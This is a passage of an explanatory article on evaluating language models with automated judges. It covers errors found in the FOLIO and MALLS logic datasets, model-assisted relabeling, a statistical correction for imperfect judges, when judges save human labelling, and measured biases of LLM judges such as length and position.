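Researchers usually test a judge against human labels, but these can be wrong far more often than the ones Seo and colleagues rechecked. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) rechecked parts of two datasets that test whether models can translate English into first-order logic, a formal language that lets software prove what follows from a set of statements. Each item's reference label is a formula, and software marks a model's translation as correct if it is logically equivalent to that formula.

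One sentence in the MALLS dataset says that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. The reference formula reversed this, stating that every relaxing vacation includes both, so a model that translated the sentence correctly would have been marked wrong.

Two reviewers with training in logic found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 items in the FOLIO dataset (42.5%) and 42 of 100 in MALLS. GPT-4 wrote MALLS, but the dataset's creators had said that people checked these test items. In FOLIO, 17 of the 202 conclusions also had the wrong label for whether they followed from the story. Of the 117 wrong FOLIO formulas, 29 had errors such as a misspelled symbol or a missing bracket, many of which a fixed rule could catch. The other 88 were well-formed but had the wrong meaning, so a person had to read them to find the error.

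The error rate per sentence is lower than 42.5%, because 73 of the FOLIO items are whole stories of about six sentences and a single bad sentence makes a story wrong. If each wrong item contains one bad sentence, about 18% of the sentences are wrong.

After the labels were corrected, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 31B on FOLIO rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, and that of GPT-4o-mini from 48.4% to 61.5%. Gemma's lead grew from 2.5 to 12.7 percentage points, so the faulty data had hidden most of its advantage. The models also received corrected lists of the symbols they were supposed to use, which may account for some of the gain. The reviewers corrected the labels without seeing the tested models' answers, so they were less likely to favour any model.

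Some items have no single correct label. The reviewers considered 51 of the 100 MALLS sentences ambiguous, for example because "either A or B" may or may not allow both. MALLS has only one reference formula for each sentence, so a model can lose points for a reasonable reading.

### Choosing which labels people check first

Brunello and colleagues also tested whether a language model could help people find wrong labels. The model reads a sentence and its reference formula and answers "yes" if it judges the formula correct, "no" if it judges it wrong, or "?" if it is unsure or the sentence is ambiguous. After a "no" or "?", it writes a new formula that replaces the old one. People first inspect any outputs that software cannot read, then the "?" items, then the "no" items and finally the "yes" items.

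With Gemma as the model, reviewing about 20% of the items brought the share of correct FOLIO labels to 90%. Reviewing the original dataset in random order would have required checking 76% of the items to reach the same level. On MALLS, reviewing 5% of the items was enough to reach 90%.

Most of the improvement in MALLS must have come from the model's new formulas. The dataset started with 58 correct labels out of 100, and human corrections to five items could raise that to 63 at most. The model's replacements therefore account for at least 27 of the 32 percentage points gained, and nobody would have checked most of those replacements.

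The test simulated a reviewer who corrected every inspected item perfectly, but real reviewers make mistakes. The two people who rechecked the datasets initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items. Automation bias may also lead reviewers to accept a plausible but wrong replacement.

This order puts the errors that the model missed at the end. Gemma answered "yes" for about half of the items, and over 97% of those labels were correct, so at most about four were wrong in FOLIO. Other models and instructions were less reliable. The averages that Brunello and colleagues report imply that only about 90% of the "yes" items in the two faulty datasets were correct across all three models they tried.

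People can estimate how many errors remain by checking a random sample of the "yes" items. If they check 100 and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%.

Seo and colleagues could not find errors that people and models shared. The same problem arises whenever people review only disagreements. In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) had one person and a language model label 1,615 claims from a white supremacist forum by whether they deserved a fact-check. A second person chose the final label only if the two labels differed or the model gave three different answers in three attempts. This person did not know which label came from the model, a sensible precaution against automatically trusting or dismissing the model's answer.

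Ocampo and colleagues report that the method saved work without reducing quality. But the best model agreed with the first person on about 59% of claims, so the second person would have seen fewer than half of them. Checking a random sample of the labels on which the first person and the model agreed would show how many mistakes they shared.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Researchers can use a faulty judge to estimate a model's accuracy if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Here, sensitivity (*s*) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate (*f*) is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. In most earlier examples, sensitivity was the share of false statements that a system flagged.

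If the model's true accuracy is *θ*, the judge accepts *sθ* of all answers because they are correct and *f*(1 − *θ*) by mistake. The total share it accepts is

*q* = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives *q* − *f* = *θ*(*s* − *f*), so

*θ* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose a judge with 95% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate accepts 80% of a model's answers. The model's true accuracy is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 77%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 769 are correct, and the judge accepts 731 of them. It also accepts 69 of the 231 incorrect answers, for a total of 800.

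The uncorrected score is only three points too high in this case, but the same judge would accept 62.5% of the answers from a model that was right half the time and about 92% from a model that was right 95% of the time. It therefore overrates weak models and underrates very strong ones, and the true gap of 45 points between these two models shrinks to 29 in the uncorrected scores.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the false-positive rate. It would be 80% if that rate were 20% instead of 30%, and 73% if the rate were 40%. Researchers also need to measure the rates on answers like those they want to grade, because a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to recognise. Wrong human labels would distort both rates. Even with accurate rates, the formula corrects only the total and can't identify the 69 wrong answers the judge accepted.

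### When a judge saves human work

People have to label answers to measure the automated judge's error rates. They could instead grade a random sample of the model's answers and use the share they find correct as an estimate of the model's accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calculates which method needs fewer human labels.

For a chosen standard error *τ*, which is the typical size of the sampling error, direct grading needs

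*θ*(1 − *θ*) / *τ*²

labels. The judge method needs

[*θ*√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − *θ*)√(*f*(1 − *f*))]² / [(*s* − *f*)²*τ*²]

labels if the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers. The most important quantity is *s* − *f*, which measures how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Grading more answers automatically cannot make up for too few human labels, because the error rates would still be uncertain.

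The table applies these formulas to the model with 77% accuracy and a standard error of two percentage points. Its last row uses the judge differently.

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| People grade a random sample | 444 |
| Corrected judge with a false-positive rate of 30% | 442 |
| Corrected judge with a false-positive rate of 10% | 194 |
| People grade random samples of the answers that the 30% judge accepted and rejected | 236 |

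The judge with a 30% false-positive rate saves almost no labeling. Even the estimate of 442 labels is too low, because the formula assumes that people can choose how many correct and incorrect answers to label, but they don't know which answers are correct before labeling them. If they used an ordinary random sample to measure the judge's error rates, they would need about 503 labels, more than for direct grading.

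Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, no judge would have reduced it.

A judge with high accuracy can still be a poor choice. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct human grading. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been right almost as often. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, needed about 31% fewer human labels than direct grading.

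Running the judge also costs money, so in the six favourable pairings it saved money overall only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. These figures come from multiple-choice questions, with the known answers used to simulate human labels. Long answers take a person more time to check, so a judge that separates good ones from bad ones could save more money on them.

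People can also use the judge to sort answers into groups before sampling. Choi and colleagues similarly grouped answers by the models' own stated confidence, drew random samples from each group and weighted the results by group size. This works even if the stated confidence is too high, as it often was. With 200 labels, the typical error for GPT-5.5 was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.56, because too many labels went to very small groups.

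The table's last row applies the same idea to a judge's verdicts. With the 30% false-positive rate, about 91% of the answers the judge accepts are correct, compared with 19% of those it rejects. Smaller samples are enough because the answers within each group are more alike than the answers as a whole. People could grade 189 accepted and 47 rejected answers and get the same precision as from 444 chosen at random, provided that the judge had graded enough answers to establish the size of each group. This would nearly halve the human work, whereas using the same judge with the correction formula would not reduce it.

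### Biases of language model judges

The correction formula assumes stable error rates, but irrelevant features of an answer can change them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured this with pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. In most tests, they used a language model to give the worse answer more of a feature, such as length or appeals to authority, and the better answer less. In others, they changed the order of the answers or claimed that most people preferred the worse one. The table shows how often a judge that had chosen the better answer switched to the worse one.

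| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 66.0% | 30.5% | 22.5% | 11.2% |
| Appeal to authority | 28.2% | 5.6% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 22.1% |
| Claimed majority support | 43.6% | 8.8% | 15.1% | 19.5% |
| Position | 52.8% | 9.1% | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| All 12 biases | 35.2% | 12.3% | 11.8% | 10.2% |

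These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current judges may be less biased. The rates also include some ordinary inconsistency. Claude switched from the better answer to the worse one 384 times and from the worse to the better 291 times, a net loss of 93 in 4,504 pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to the worse answer 1,087 times and to the better one 118 times, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

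A simple rule reduces position bias by having the judge grade each pair in both orders and counting its choice only if it is the same both times. Other biases are harder to remove. Zhou and colleagues trained a small judge on examples of the 12 biases and lowered its overall bias rate from 26.9% to 10.8%. But this judge did better on the altered pairs (77.4% correct) than on the originals (72.1%). It may have learned to treat features such as citations as signs of a bad answer, in which case it could penalise a good answer that cites its sources.

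### When a model filters the test

Adding a feature to an answer can accidentally make it better or worse. To remove such cases, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose between the altered answers in nine of the 12 test sets. They kept only the pairs where the model's choice matched the original human preference, which removed 1,496 of 4,500 pairs (33%).

Some of these pairs should probably have been removed. But the filter would also remove a pair if the added feature had led Gemini to choose the wrong answer, and those cases matter most in a test of bias. In the gender and race tests, the researchers only added a phrase such as "I am a woman" before the better answer. The filter still removed 173 of 500 pairs from the gender test and 203 of 500 from the race test. Either the phrase had affected Gemini's choice or Gemini's choice would have differed from the original human one anyway,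 and a person should have checked the pair in both cases.

The remaining pairs also seem easier for language models. Before any alteration, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the human choice on 95% of the pairs that stayed in the gender test and 90% of those in the race test, compared with about 80% in the position test, which had no filter.

If a filter removes the items on which a model and the human labels disagree, people who check only the remaining items will overestimate how well models agree with human judgement. Suppose the model and the labels agree on 800 of 1,000 items and the filter removes the other 200. Even a careful review of the 800 cannot show whether the model or the labels were wrong about the 200. Brunello and colleagues warn of a similar loss when a training set includes only items that received a "yes", which may discard the most difficult half of the data.

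Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter their training data and found that a model from another company made the same decision in 83.7% of cases. This is only a partial check on the filter, because both models could share a bias. Having people review a random sample of the removed items and reporting each judge's results with and without the filter would be more informative.
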